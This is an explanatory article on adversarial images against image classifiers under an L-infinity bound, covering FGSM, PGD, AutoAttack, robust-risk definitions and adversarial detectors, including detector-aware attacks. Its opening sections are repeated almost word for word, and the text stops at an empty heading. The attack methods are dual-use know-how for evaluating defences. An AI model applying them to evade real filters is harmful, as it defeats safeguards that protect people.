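# Detecting adversarial images under an L-infinity bound, alone and with ensemble defences

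## The L-infinity bound, robust classification and detection

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to see, so that an image classifier labels it wrongly. An image classifier is a program that gives each picture one label from a fixed list. Researchers have studied this weakness in neural networks since about 2013. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say that attackers could use it to get images past a pornography filter, get advertisements past an ad-blocker, or make a self-driving car misread road signs, although they doubt that many real attackers would gain from the last of these.

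In robust classification, the defender tries to build a classifier that gives the right label even to the altered picture. The defender can instead add a detector, which accepts each input or rejects it as adversarial. Either approach can use an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models or detectors into one decision. Researchers disagree about the value of ensembles and about whether detection is easier than robust classification. Detection seems easier because the defender only has to notice that something is wrong, not work out what the original picture showed. Much of the disagreement on both questions is about how to define and count success.

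### An image as a list of numbers

Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 colour pictures in ten classes such as truck and airplane. Each picture is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a classifier receives each picture as 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Image files usually store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide them by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1.

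The L-infinity distance between two images is the largest change to any single value:

d(x, x′) = max over i of |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|

If 3,071 values differ by 0.01 and the last differs by 0.02, the L-infinity distance is 0.02, the largest difference. An L-infinity bound caps this distance at a fixed number, epsilon (ε). The attacker may change every value in the picture, but none by more than epsilon.

The usual epsilon for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031, though some researchers dispute this choice. It allows each value in an image to move up to eight steps in either direction on the 0–255 scale. A value of 128 can become anything from 120 to 136, and a value of 250 anything from 242 to 255, because 255 is the maximum. With 17 choices for each of 3,072 values, there are roughly 10 to the power 3,780 permitted images around a single original, too many to check one by one.

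Many papers on detection measure changes by L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker moves all 3,072 values by the full 8/255, the L2 distance is 0.0314 × √3,072, or about 1.74, which is the most that any attack within the L-infinity bound can reach. But an attacker who changes a single value from 0 to 1 exceeds the L-infinity bound by a factor of about 32, with an L2 distance of only 1. Results under one measure therefore can't be converted into results under the other. Carlini and colleagues ask that anyone who claims to have broken a defence do so within the bound stated for it. An attack outside that bound may be useful to know about, but it doesn't contradict what was claimed for the defence.

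Epsilon also has a natural upper limit. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out that an attacker who may change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey, which no classifier can label correctly. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban had reported 70% accuracy at an epsilon of 0.7, but they had tested against only one weak attack, which did not produce the grey image.

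*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear classifier to explain why changes as small as 0.031 can matter. A linear classifier multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by epsilon and lowers every value that has a negative weight by epsilon, the total moves by εmn, where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight. Epsilon stays the same for a larger picture, but the shift grows with n. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so with weights of size 0.01 and an epsilon of 8/255 (about 0.031), the shift is about 0.96, which could easily be enough to change a decision. If a coin toss decided whether each value went up or down, most of the changes would cancel, and the typical shift would be smaller by a factor of √3,072, or about 55. Neural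 networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way.

A defender therefore learns very little from tests with random noise about how a system will withstand an attacker, who does not sample at random. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random trials have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

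### How an attacker searches inside the bound

Most attacks use the gradient of the classifier's loss. The loss is a number that is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability, and the gradient records, for each value in the picture, whether a small increase would push the loss up or down. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step:

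x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the clean image, y its correct label, θ the parameters of the classifier and L the loss. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly epsilon. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) notes that epsilon is both the limit on the change and its size. Some values may now lie below 0 or above 1, and software such as the library documented in the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) can clip them back into the valid range.

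Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = clip(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

The step size is α. After each step, clipping moves any value more than epsilon from its original back to the edge of the permitted range, so the image stays within the bound as the attack continues. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with an epsilon of 8, on the 0–255 scale. Without the random starting point that they added, a value that starts at 128 and is pushed up at every step goes to 130, 132, 134 and 136, then stays at 136 for the last three steps.

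Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD during training, and taught the classifier to label the attacked images correctly. This method, adversarial training, gave them a CIFAR-10 classifier that was right on 87.3% of clean test images. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Later work has improved on these numbers. The classifier was the same in every test, so the drop from one attack to the next came from the attacks. Accuracy measured with a particular attack is only an upper limit on accuracy under the best possible attack, and if the attack is weak, that limit can be far too high.

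PGD can also fail for reasons unrelated to how robust the classifier is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two such reasons, the fixed step size and the usual loss, cross-entropy. When the classifier is extremely confident, the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks towards zero until the computer rounds it to exactly zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. On one CIFAR-10 defence, at an epsilon of 0.031, almost every gradient entry was zero and PGD achieved nothing. Dividing the classifier's raw output scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, made PGD's estimate of robustness much more accurate. Researchers call this kind of failure gradient masking. The adversarial images still exist, but the attack cannot find them.

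Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, halving it when progress stalls and restarting from the best image so far. One uses cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a ratio of score differences, which does not change when the scores are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, is a different gradient-based method. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and sends the classifier 5,000 queries. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein applied the set to more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than 10%. Even so, they described AutoAttack as a minimum test and did not claim it was the strongest attack possible.

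Robust accuracy can be overstated if attacks are evaluated separately rather than combined image by image. Suppose two attacks each succeed on 30 images out of 100, and on different ones. A researcher who reports only one of them gives a robust accuracy of 70%, but an attacker can try both, so the true figure is at most 40%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends choosing the best attack separately for each image.

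AutoAttack became the usual test for robust classifiers. By 2022, the public leaderboard RobustBench listed AutoAttack results for more than 120 defence models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still calls it a popular benchmark and runs it on 1,024 images per model. AutoAttack is much less useful for testing detectors, because its losses reward a wrong label and contain no term for evading a detector. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) observed that detection had neither a comparable benchmark nor a long-standing baseline, which made it hard for readers to judge whether a new claim was credible.

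### What counts as an error

Tramèr also set out definitions that put classifiers and detectors on the same scale. Ordinary risk is the share of clean images that a system f gets wrong:

risk = E[ 1{f(x) ≠ y} ]

E stands for the average over images x and their correct labels y, and 1{…} is 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Robust risk replaces the clean image with the worst image inside the bound:

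robust risk = E[ max over x′ within ε of x of 1{f(x′) ≠ y} ]

An original image counts as a failure if even one image within epsilon of it produces an error. Robust accuracy is one minus this risk. Attackers optimise the loss instead of the quantity in braces because that quantity jumps between 0 and 1 and has no useful gradient.

A system with a detector has one more possible output, "reject", written ⊥. Its robust risk with detection is:

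robust risk with detection = E[ max over x′ within ε of x of 1{f(x) ≠ y, or f(x′) is neither y nor ⊥} ]

So the system succeeds on an image if it accepts the clean version and labels it correctly, and if it rejects or correctly labels every altered version within the bound. Robust accuracy with detection is again one minus the risk. (Tramèr uses these definitions to prove that robust detection at epsilon and robust classification at half of epsilon are equivalent, apart from computing time.)

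The condition on the clean image counts rejecting it as an error. Without this condition, a detector that rejects every input would have a robust risk of zero, because no attacker could get a wrong label past it, even though the system would never classify an image. With the condition, the detector's robust risk is 100%.

The definition still does not penalise a detector for rejecting an image that differs from a clean one only by slight, harmless noise, even when the classifier would have labelled it correctly. Carlini and colleagues note that in some settings a system must classify ordinary noisy inputs correctly, and a detector could have a very low robust risk and still be useless in those settings.

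### Three events, and one worked example

Papers on detection often fail to distinguish between an attack changing the label, the detector flagging the image, and the whole system failing. The system fails only if the label is wrong and the detector accepts the image, so an attack does not succeed under the definition above if the detector flags the image or the label stays correct.

In an example with 1,000 test images, the classifier labels 950 correctly when they are clean, and the detector rejects 50 of the 1,000 clean images. An attacker then tries to change the label of each of those 950 by altering the image, and succeeds with 900. The detector accepts 45 of the 900 altered images.

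| Measure | Count | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the classifier on clean images | 50 of 1,000 | 5% |
| False positive rate (clean images that the detector rejects) | 50 of 1,000 | 5% |
| Bypass rate (label-changing attacks that the detector accepts) | 45 of 900 | 5% |
| Robust accuracy without the detector, against this attack | 50 of 1,000 | 5% |
| Robust accuracy with detection, against this attack | at least 855 of 1,000 | at least 85.5% |

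Four of the figures are 5%, but each measures something different. The last row depends on how many images fail in at least one of three ways: 50 got a wrong label when clean, the detector rejected 50 when clean, and 45 attacks got through. If no image fails in more than one way, 145 fail and 855 remain, which is 85.5%. Overlap can only raise this figure. If every clean image that the detector rejected also failed in one of the other two ways, 95 images fail and the figure is 90.5%. Tramèr uses a quicker bound for papers that report only rates. He adds the false positive rate, the share of attacks that the detector misses and the clean error. Here they total 15%, so robust accuracy with detection is at least 85%. This is half a point below 85.5% because he applies the 5% bypass rate to all 1,000 images, while the attack changed the label of only 900.

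The detector raises the system's robust accuracy from 5% to at least 85.5%, so nearly all of the claimed security depends on the bypass rate. "At least" accounts only for overlap between the lists. These figures are for one attack, and a better attack within the same bound could get more images past the detector, which would bring the robust accuracy with detection below 85.5%.

A paper may instead report a detection rate over all attempted attacks, including those that never changed the label. This rate can overstate or understate how well a detector catches successful attacks. Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 images with a weak method and changes only 300 labels. One detector flags all 700 failures and 150 of the successes, so its detection rate is 85%, but it misses half of the successes. Another flags 285 of the successes and none of the failures, so its detection rate is only 28.5%,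 but its bypass rate is 5%. I would use the second detector to protect a classifier.

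## The L-infinity bound, robust classification and detection

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to see, so that an image classifier mislabels it. An image classifier is a program that gives each picture one label from a fixed list. Researchers have studied this weakness in neural networks since about 2013. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write that attackers could use it to get images past a pornography filter, make an ad-blocker treat advertisements as ordinary content, or make a self-driving car misread road signs, although they doubt that many real attackers would gain from attacking road signs.

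A defender can use robust classification, which means building a classifier that labels even altered pictures correctly, or add a detector that accepts each input or rejects it as adversarial. Either approach can use an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models or detectors into one decision. Researchers disagree about how much ensembles help and about whether detection is easier than robust classification, given that the defender only has to notice that something is wrong, not work out what the original picture showed. Much of the disagreement on both questions comes from how people define and count success.

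### An image as a list of numbers

CIFAR-10, a dataset that much of this research uses, contains 60,000 colour pictures in ten classes, such as truck and airplane. Each picture is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a classifier receives each picture as 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Image files usually store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide them by 255 to get values between 0 and 1.

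The L-infinity distance between two images is the largest change to any single value:

d(x, x′) = max over i of |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|

If 3,071 values differ by 0.01 and the last one differs by 0.02, the L-infinity distance is 0.02. An L-infinity bound caps this distance at a fixed number, epsilon (ε). The attacker may change every value in the picture, but none by more than epsilon.

The usual epsilon for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031, though some researchers dispute this choice. On the 0–255 scale, each value can move up or down by at most eight steps. A value of 128 can end anywhere from 120 to 136, and a value of 250 anywhere from 242 to 255, because 255 is the maximum. With 17 choices for each of an image's 3,072 values, there are roughly 10 to the power 3,780 permitted pictures around a single original, too many to check one by one.

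Many papers on detection measure changes by L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker moves all 3,072 values by the full 8/255, the L2 distance is 0.0314 × √3,072, or about 1.74, and no attack within the L-infinity bound can exceed that. But an attack with a smaller L2 distance can still break the L-infinity bound. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives an L2 distance of only 1, yet the change is about 32 times what the L-infinity bound allows. Results under one measure therefore do not convert directly into results under the other. Carlini and colleagues ask anyone who claims to have broken a defence to do so within the bound stated for that defence. An attack outside the bound may be useful to know about, but the defence's designers never claimed to stop it.

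Epsilon also has an upper limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may move every value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey, which no classifier can label correctly. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban had reported 70% accuracy at an epsilon of 0.7, but they had tested against only one weak attack.

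Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear classifier to explain why changes as small as 0.031 can matter. A linear classifier multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by epsilon and lowers every value that has a negative weight by epsilon, the total moves by εmn, where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight. A larger picture therefore allows a larger shift at the same epsilon. With weights of size 0.01 and a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, the shift at 8/255 is about 0.96, which could easily be enough to change a decision. If the direction of each change is random instead, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is smaller by a factor of √3,072, or about 55. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow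 and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way.

Defenders therefore learn very little from testing with random noise. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random trials have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker could still find one, because attackers do not sample at random.

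### How an attacker searches inside the bound

Most attacks use the gradient of the classifier's loss. The loss is a number that is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability, and the gradient records, for each value in the picture, whether a small increase would push the loss up or down. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step:

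x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the clean image, y its correct label, θ the parameters of the classifier and L the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly epsilon. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) notes that epsilon is therefore both the limit on the change and its size. Some values may now lie below 0 or above 1. Software such as the CleverHans library, documented in the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), can clip these back into the valid range.

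Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = clip(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

The step size is α. After each step, clipping moves any pixel value that differs from its original by more than epsilon back to the edge of the permitted range. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with an epsilon of 8, on the 0–255 scale. Without the random starting point they added, a value that starts at 128 and is pushed upward at every step would go to 130, 132, 134 and 136, then stay at 136 for the last three steps.

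Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD during training and taught the classifier the correct labels of the attacked images. This method, adversarial training, gave them a CIFAR-10 classifier with an accuracy of 87.3% on clean test images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Later work has improved on these numbers. Because the classifier did not change between the tests, the drop from one attack to the next was due to the attacks. Accuracy measured with a particular attack is therefore only an upper limit on the accuracy under the best possible attack, and with a weak attack that limit can be far above the true value.

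PGD can also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with security. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies two of them, the fixed step size and the usual loss, cross-entropy. When the classifier is extremely confident, the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks towards zero, until the computer rounds it to exactly zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein showed this on one CIFAR-10 defence at an epsilon of 0.031, where almost every gradient entry was zero and PGD was ineffective. When they divided the classifier's raw output scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, PGD gave a much more accurate estimate of the defence's robustness. Researchers call this kind of failure gradient masking, because adversarial images still exist but the attack cannot find them.

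Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, halving it when progress stalls and restarting from the best image so far. One uses cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a ratio of score differences that doesn't change when the scores are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, also uses gradients but has a different design. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and sends the classifier up to 5,000 queries. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10%. They described AutoAttack as a minimum test and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

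Counting image by image matters because different attacks can succeed on different images. Suppose two attacks each succeed on 30 images out of 100, with no image in common. A researcher who reports only the stronger attack gives a robust accuracy of 70%, but an attacker can try both, so the true figure is at most 40%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends picking the best attack separately for each image.

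AutoAttack became a common way to evaluate robust classifiers. By 2022 the public leaderboard RobustBench covered more than 120 defence models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still calls AutoAttack a popular benchmark and runs it on 1,024 images per model. AutoAttack is much less useful for evaluating detectors, because its losses reward a wrong label and contain no term for evading a detector. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) observed that detection had neither a comparable benchmark nor a long-standing baseline, so readers found it hard to judge whether a new claim was credible.

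### What counts as an error

Tramèr set out definitions that put classifiers and detectors on the same scale. Ordinary risk is the share of clean images that a system f gets wrong:

risk = E[ 1{f(x) ≠ y} ]

E stands for the average over images x and their correct labels y, and 1{…} is 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Robust risk replaces the clean image with the worst image inside the bound:

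robust risk = E[ max over x′ within ε of x of 1{f(x′) ≠ y} ]

An original image counts as a failure if any image within epsilon of it is misclassified. Robust accuracy is one minus this risk. The quantity in braces jumps between 0 and 1 and has no useful gradient, so attackers use the loss instead.

A system with a detector has one more possible output, "reject", written ⊥. Its robust risk with detection is:

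robust risk with detection = E[ max over x′ within ε of x of 1{f(x) ≠ y, or f(x′) is neither y nor ⊥} ]

So the system succeeds on an image if it accepts the clean version and labels it correctly, and if it rejects or correctly labels every altered version within the bound. Robust accuracy with detection is again one minus the risk. (Tramèr uses these definitions to prove that robust detection at epsilon and robust classification at half of epsilon are equivalent, apart from computing time.)

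The condition on the clean image counts rejecting it as an error, so a detector that rejects everything has a robust risk of 100%. Without the condition, this detector would have a robust risk of zero, because no attacker could get a wrong label past it, even though the system would never label anything.

The definition is still lenient in that it does not penalize a detector for rejecting an image that differs from a clean one by a trace of harmless noise, even when the classifier would have labelled it correctly. Carlini and colleagues note that in some settings a system must classify ordinary noisy inputs correctly, and a detector could score very well on this measure and still be useless there.

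### Three events, and one worked example

Papers on detection often conflate three possible outcomes of an attack: the classifier mislabels the image, the detector flags it, and the whole system fails. Under the definition above, an attack succeeds only if the whole system fails, which requires the classifier to mislabel the image and the detector to accept it.

In a hypothetical test on 1,000 clean images, the classifier labels 950 correctly and the detector rejects 50 of the 1,000. An attacker then alters each of the 950 correctly labelled images, changing the classifier's label for 900 of them. The detector accepts 45 of those 900.

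| Measure | Count | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the classifier on clean images | 50 of 1,000 | 5% |
| False positive rate (clean images that the detector rejects) | 50 of 1,000 | 5% |
| Bypass rate (label-changing attacks that the detector accepts) | 45 of 900 | 5% |
| Robust accuracy without the detector, against this attack | 50 of 1,000 | 5% |
| Robust accuracy with detection, against this attack | at least 855 of 1,000 | at least 85.5% |

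Four of the figures are 5%, but each measures something different. The last row is calculated from three groups of failed images: 50 with a wrong label when clean, 50 that the detector rejected when clean, and 45 whose attacks got through. If no image is in two groups, 145 images fail and 855 remain, which is 85.5%. Any overlap raises this figure, up to 90.5% if every clean image that the detector rejected also fails for another reason, leaving 95 failures. For papers that report only rates, Tramèr uses a quicker bound, which adds the false positive rate, the share of attacks that the detector misses and the clean error. Here they total 15%, so robust accuracy with detection is at least 85%. This is half a point lower than 85.5% because he applies the 5% bypass rate to all 1,000 images, although the attack changed the label of only 900.

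The detector raises the system from 5% to at least 85.5%, so nearly all of the claimed security depends on the bypass rate. "At least" allows only for overlap between the lists. A better attack within the same bound could get more images past the detector, which would lower the figure.

Some researchers report a detection rate over all attempted attacks, including those that never changed the label. This rate can overstate or understate how well a detector catches successful attacks. Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 images with a weak method and changes only 300 labels. A detector that flags all 700 failures and 150 of the successes has a detection rate of 85%, but it misses half of the successful attacks, so its bypass rate is 50%. Another detector that flags 285 of the successes and none of the failures has a bypass rate of only 5%, even though its detection rate is 28.5%.

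### Thresholds and false alarms

Most detectors compute a score for each input and reject the input if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more clean images. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this tradeoff by plotting the true positive rate (the share of attacked images that the detector rejects) against the false positive rate for every threshold. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) recommend reporting the whole curve or, failing that, the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate. They argue that accuracy alone is not enough because a detector with 60% accuracy may be very useful if it never rejects a clean image, but worthless if most of its errors are rejections of clean images.

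Papers often summarise the curve by the area under it (AUC), which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing. The AUC is the chance that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one. Two detectors with the same AUC can perform quite differently. A detector that scores 95% of attacked images above every clean image and the other 5% below every clean image has an AUC of 0.95, and it catches 95% of attacks with no false positives. A detector that scores 5% of clean images above every attacked image and the other 95% below every attacked image also has an AUC of 0.95, but it catches no attacks at a 1% false positive rate. Tramèr found that he could not derive a useful bound on robust risk from an AUC alone.

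Even at a good point on the curve, most of a detector's alarms can be false if attacks are rare. Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, and the detector catches 95% of attacks with a false positive rate of 5%. Among 10,000 inputs there are on average 0.95 true alarms and 9,999 × 0.05, or about 500, false ones, so about one alarm in 527 is real. At a false positive rate of 1%, about one in 106 is real. For half of all alarms to be real, the rate would have to fall to about one clean image in 10,500. Robust accuracy with detection does not reflect how rare attacks are, since it tests every image both clean and under attack. Carlini and colleagues note that a defender may be unwilling to give up any accuracy on clean images where attacks are very unlikely and errors on them do little harm.

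### What the attacker aims at and knows

In the worked example, 45 attacks got past the detector. How much a defender can learn from this depends on whether the attacker was trying to evade the detector. In a static attack, the attacker targets only the classifier, so any image that gets past the detector does so by luck. In a detector-aware, or adaptive, attack, the attacker wants the classifier to mislabel the image and the detector to accept it. Carlini and Wagner describe how to do this by defining a single function that is lowest when the image fools the classifier and the detector accepts it as natural, then minimising that function with a strong iterative attack. Under an L-infinity bound, this can be PGD with a different objective and the same clipping.

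Attackers differ in knowledge as well as aim, and Carlini and Wagner distinguish three cases. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists, and can only mount a static attack. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the parameters of both the classifier and the detector and can compute gradients through both. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but does not have the trained detector or the exact training data. This attacker can train a substitute, attack it, and rely on transfer, the tendency of an image made to fool one model to also fool another.

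Carlini and colleagues argue that defenders should assume that attackers know the defence fully. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which a system must stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. The defender may keep a small secret, like an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Fresh randomness for each input can qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

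They regard tests against static attacks as necessary but of very limited use. They also report that Carlini and Wagner included the zero-knowledge case only to show that some detectors failed even there. Carlini and Wagner regret not having made this explicit, and discourage later researchers from citing their paper to justify the zero-knowledge assumption. Papers have continued to use the assumption. *Attack as Defense* (2021), which proposes a detector, compares it with earlier methods assuming that the attacker is unaware of any detection. It concedes that an attacker might find out, and separately tests its own method against detector-aware attacks. It does not run the same attack on the earlier methods, arguing that such attacks usually have to be adapted to each defence. This is a fair practical reason, but it means that the comparison between the methods relies on static attacks.

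## The view that attacked images leave measurable traces

The case for detection is that a change too small for a person to see can still be easy to measure. If gradient-based attacks leave similar patterns across many images, a detector can look for those patterns.

In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) argued that the attacks they tried must change images in fairly regular ways, because their small detector network recognised these attacks on test images it had not seen in training. An attacker could in principle choose irregularly among many different changes, which would leave a detector little to learn. They also argued that a detector leaves the attacker fewer options, because they expected only a small part of the images that fool the classifier to fool the detector too.

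Most scores in this literature come from static attacks, so even high scores do not measure the worst case within the bound.

### A second network trained on attacked images

The most direct approach is to train a second network to tell clean images from attacked ones. Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, trained a classifier on clean images, used its gradients to make an attacked copy of each, and trained a detector to output 0 for originals and 1 for copies. On CIFAR-10, the attacks (FGSM and a variant that aims for a chosen label) cut the classifier's accuracy from 82.8% to 15.0%. In a run with epsilon 0.03, the detector caught 99.97% of the attacked test images and wrongly flagged 0.04% of the clean ones.

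Those figures come from training and testing on the same kind of attack at the same strength. At an epsilon of 0.01 the detector caught only 0.3% of attacks, a weakness that *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) also describes. A detector trained on FGSM images did poorly against JSMA, an attack that changes one pixel at a time, and vice versa. When Gong and colleagues trained one detector on both attacks, its accuracy was above 99% on each. The network could learn the trace each attack left, but it needed examples of both attacks.

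Gong and colleagues also attacked the detector by altering images that had already fooled the classifier, this time along the detector's gradient. The detector still flagged all of them, and they concluded that it was robust to a second round of attack. However, it also flagged about 99% of clean images altered in the same way. One possible reason is that FGSM moves every value by a fixed amount, so the step meant to hide the first trace leaves another of the same kind. An attack that takes many small steps might not leave such a trace.

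Metzen and colleagues built a detector that takes as input the classifier's activations, the numbers that one of its layers passes to the next, rather than the pixels. The detector is a small branch attached to a middle layer of a 32-layer network that correctly classified 91.3% of clean CIFAR-10 test images. They kept the classifier's weights fixed and trained only the branch, which outputs an estimated probability that the input is adversarial. For the L-infinity attacks, epsilon ranged from 1 to 4 on the 0–255 scale, well below the usual 8.

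They trained a separate detector for each attack and tested it on an equal mix of clean and attacked images. Detection accuracy was above 80% for every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% for every attack that pushed it below 10%. They did not give false positive rates with these figures. On an equal mix, 90% accuracy means the false positive rate and the share of missed attacks add to 20%, so the false positive rate could be anything from 0 to 20%.

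On pictures from ten classes of ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs, detection accuracy was at least 85% in every setting except a weak L2 attack, where the detector did no better than chance. But a detector trained on a stronger version of the same attack reached 78% on the weak version, so the weak attack did leave a trace that the first detector had not learned to find. This is good evidence that attacks leave traces, though not that any one detector is reliable.

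Metzen and colleagues also ran a detector-aware attack. They changed the PGD-style update so that it follows two gradients at once:

xᵗ⁺¹ = clip(xᵗ + α · [(1 − σ) · sign(∇L_cls) + σ · sign(∇L_det)])

L_cls is the classifier's loss, and L_det is high when the detector gives a low probability of attack. The weight σ sets how much the attacker prioritises fooling the detector. At σ = 0.3, a pixel value moves by the full step if the two gradients have the same sign there. If the signs differ, it moves by 0.4 of a step in the direction that increases the classifier's loss. With an epsilon of only 1 on the 0–255 scale, and σ at 0.3 or 0.4, the detector's accuracy fell close to chance while the classifier's stayed below 30%. Training the detector against such attacks brought its accuracy back above 70%.

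### Distance from clean images

A defender with few attacked images can instead describe what clean images look like and measure how far a new image is from them. Pixel values don't work for this, because an attacked image is always within epsilon of a clean one. Researchers use the activations of one of the classifier's later layers, which an attack usually has to alter to change the label. In the formulas below, z is the list of these activations for the new image.

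Kernel density estimation, which Feinman and colleagues applied to this problem in 2017, measures how crowded the neighbourhood of z is:

density(z) = (1/N) · Σᵢ exp(−‖z − zᵢ‖² / h²)

The zᵢ are the activations of N clean training images from the class the classifier chose, and h sets how quickly each one's influence fades with distance. Suppose h is 1 and three clean images are at distances 1, 1 and 2 from the new one. The density is then about 0.25. If all three are one unit further away, it is about 0.012, or 20 times lower. The detector rejects images whose density is below a threshold.

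Mahalanobis distance summarises the clean images by their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each activation varies and how the activations vary together. Its square is:

M(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Multiplying by the inverse of Σ gives more weight to deviations in directions where clean images vary little. For example, if two uncorrelated activations have variances of 4 and 0.01, an image 2 away from the mean on the first activation alone has M = 4/4 = 1. An image 0.5 away on the second alone has M = 0.25/0.01 = 25, so it is far more suspicious by this measure even though its Euclidean distance from the mean is smaller. In the version Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018, each class has its own mean, all classes share one covariance matrix, and the score is the distance to the nearest class mean.

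Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. On a line, doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours, on a flat surface it quadruples it, and in d dimensions it multiplies it by 2 to the power d. An estimate of d from the distances r₁ to r_k to the k nearest neighbours is:

LID(z) = −[ (1/k) · Σᵢ ln(rᵢ / r_k) ]⁻¹

With four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, this gives about 1.7, while neighbours at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give about 12.5. The idea is that clean images lie near a surface of fairly low dimension, and that an attack pushes an image off this surface to where it has no close neighbours but many at nearly the same distance. A high value is therefore a sign of an attack.

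How well these measures work depends heavily on the classifier and the attack. Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, re-tested Lee's Mahalanobis detector on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, at an epsilon of 8/255. On the Wide-ResNet classifier, a version tuned separately for each attack had an AUC of 0.999 against PGD but only 0.671 against FGSM. They also tested a version that assumes no knowledge of the attack. Against PGD, its AUC was 0.983 on ConvNeXt-Tiny but 0.131 on ResNet34, far below the 0.5 of random guessing, so on ResNet34 the attacked images usually looked more normal than the clean ones. Reversing the score would have given 0.869, but a defender could not have known to do this without seeing PGD images first. PGD left a large trace on all three classifiers, but on ResNet34 it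 shifted the score in the opposite direction.

### Predictions that change when the image does

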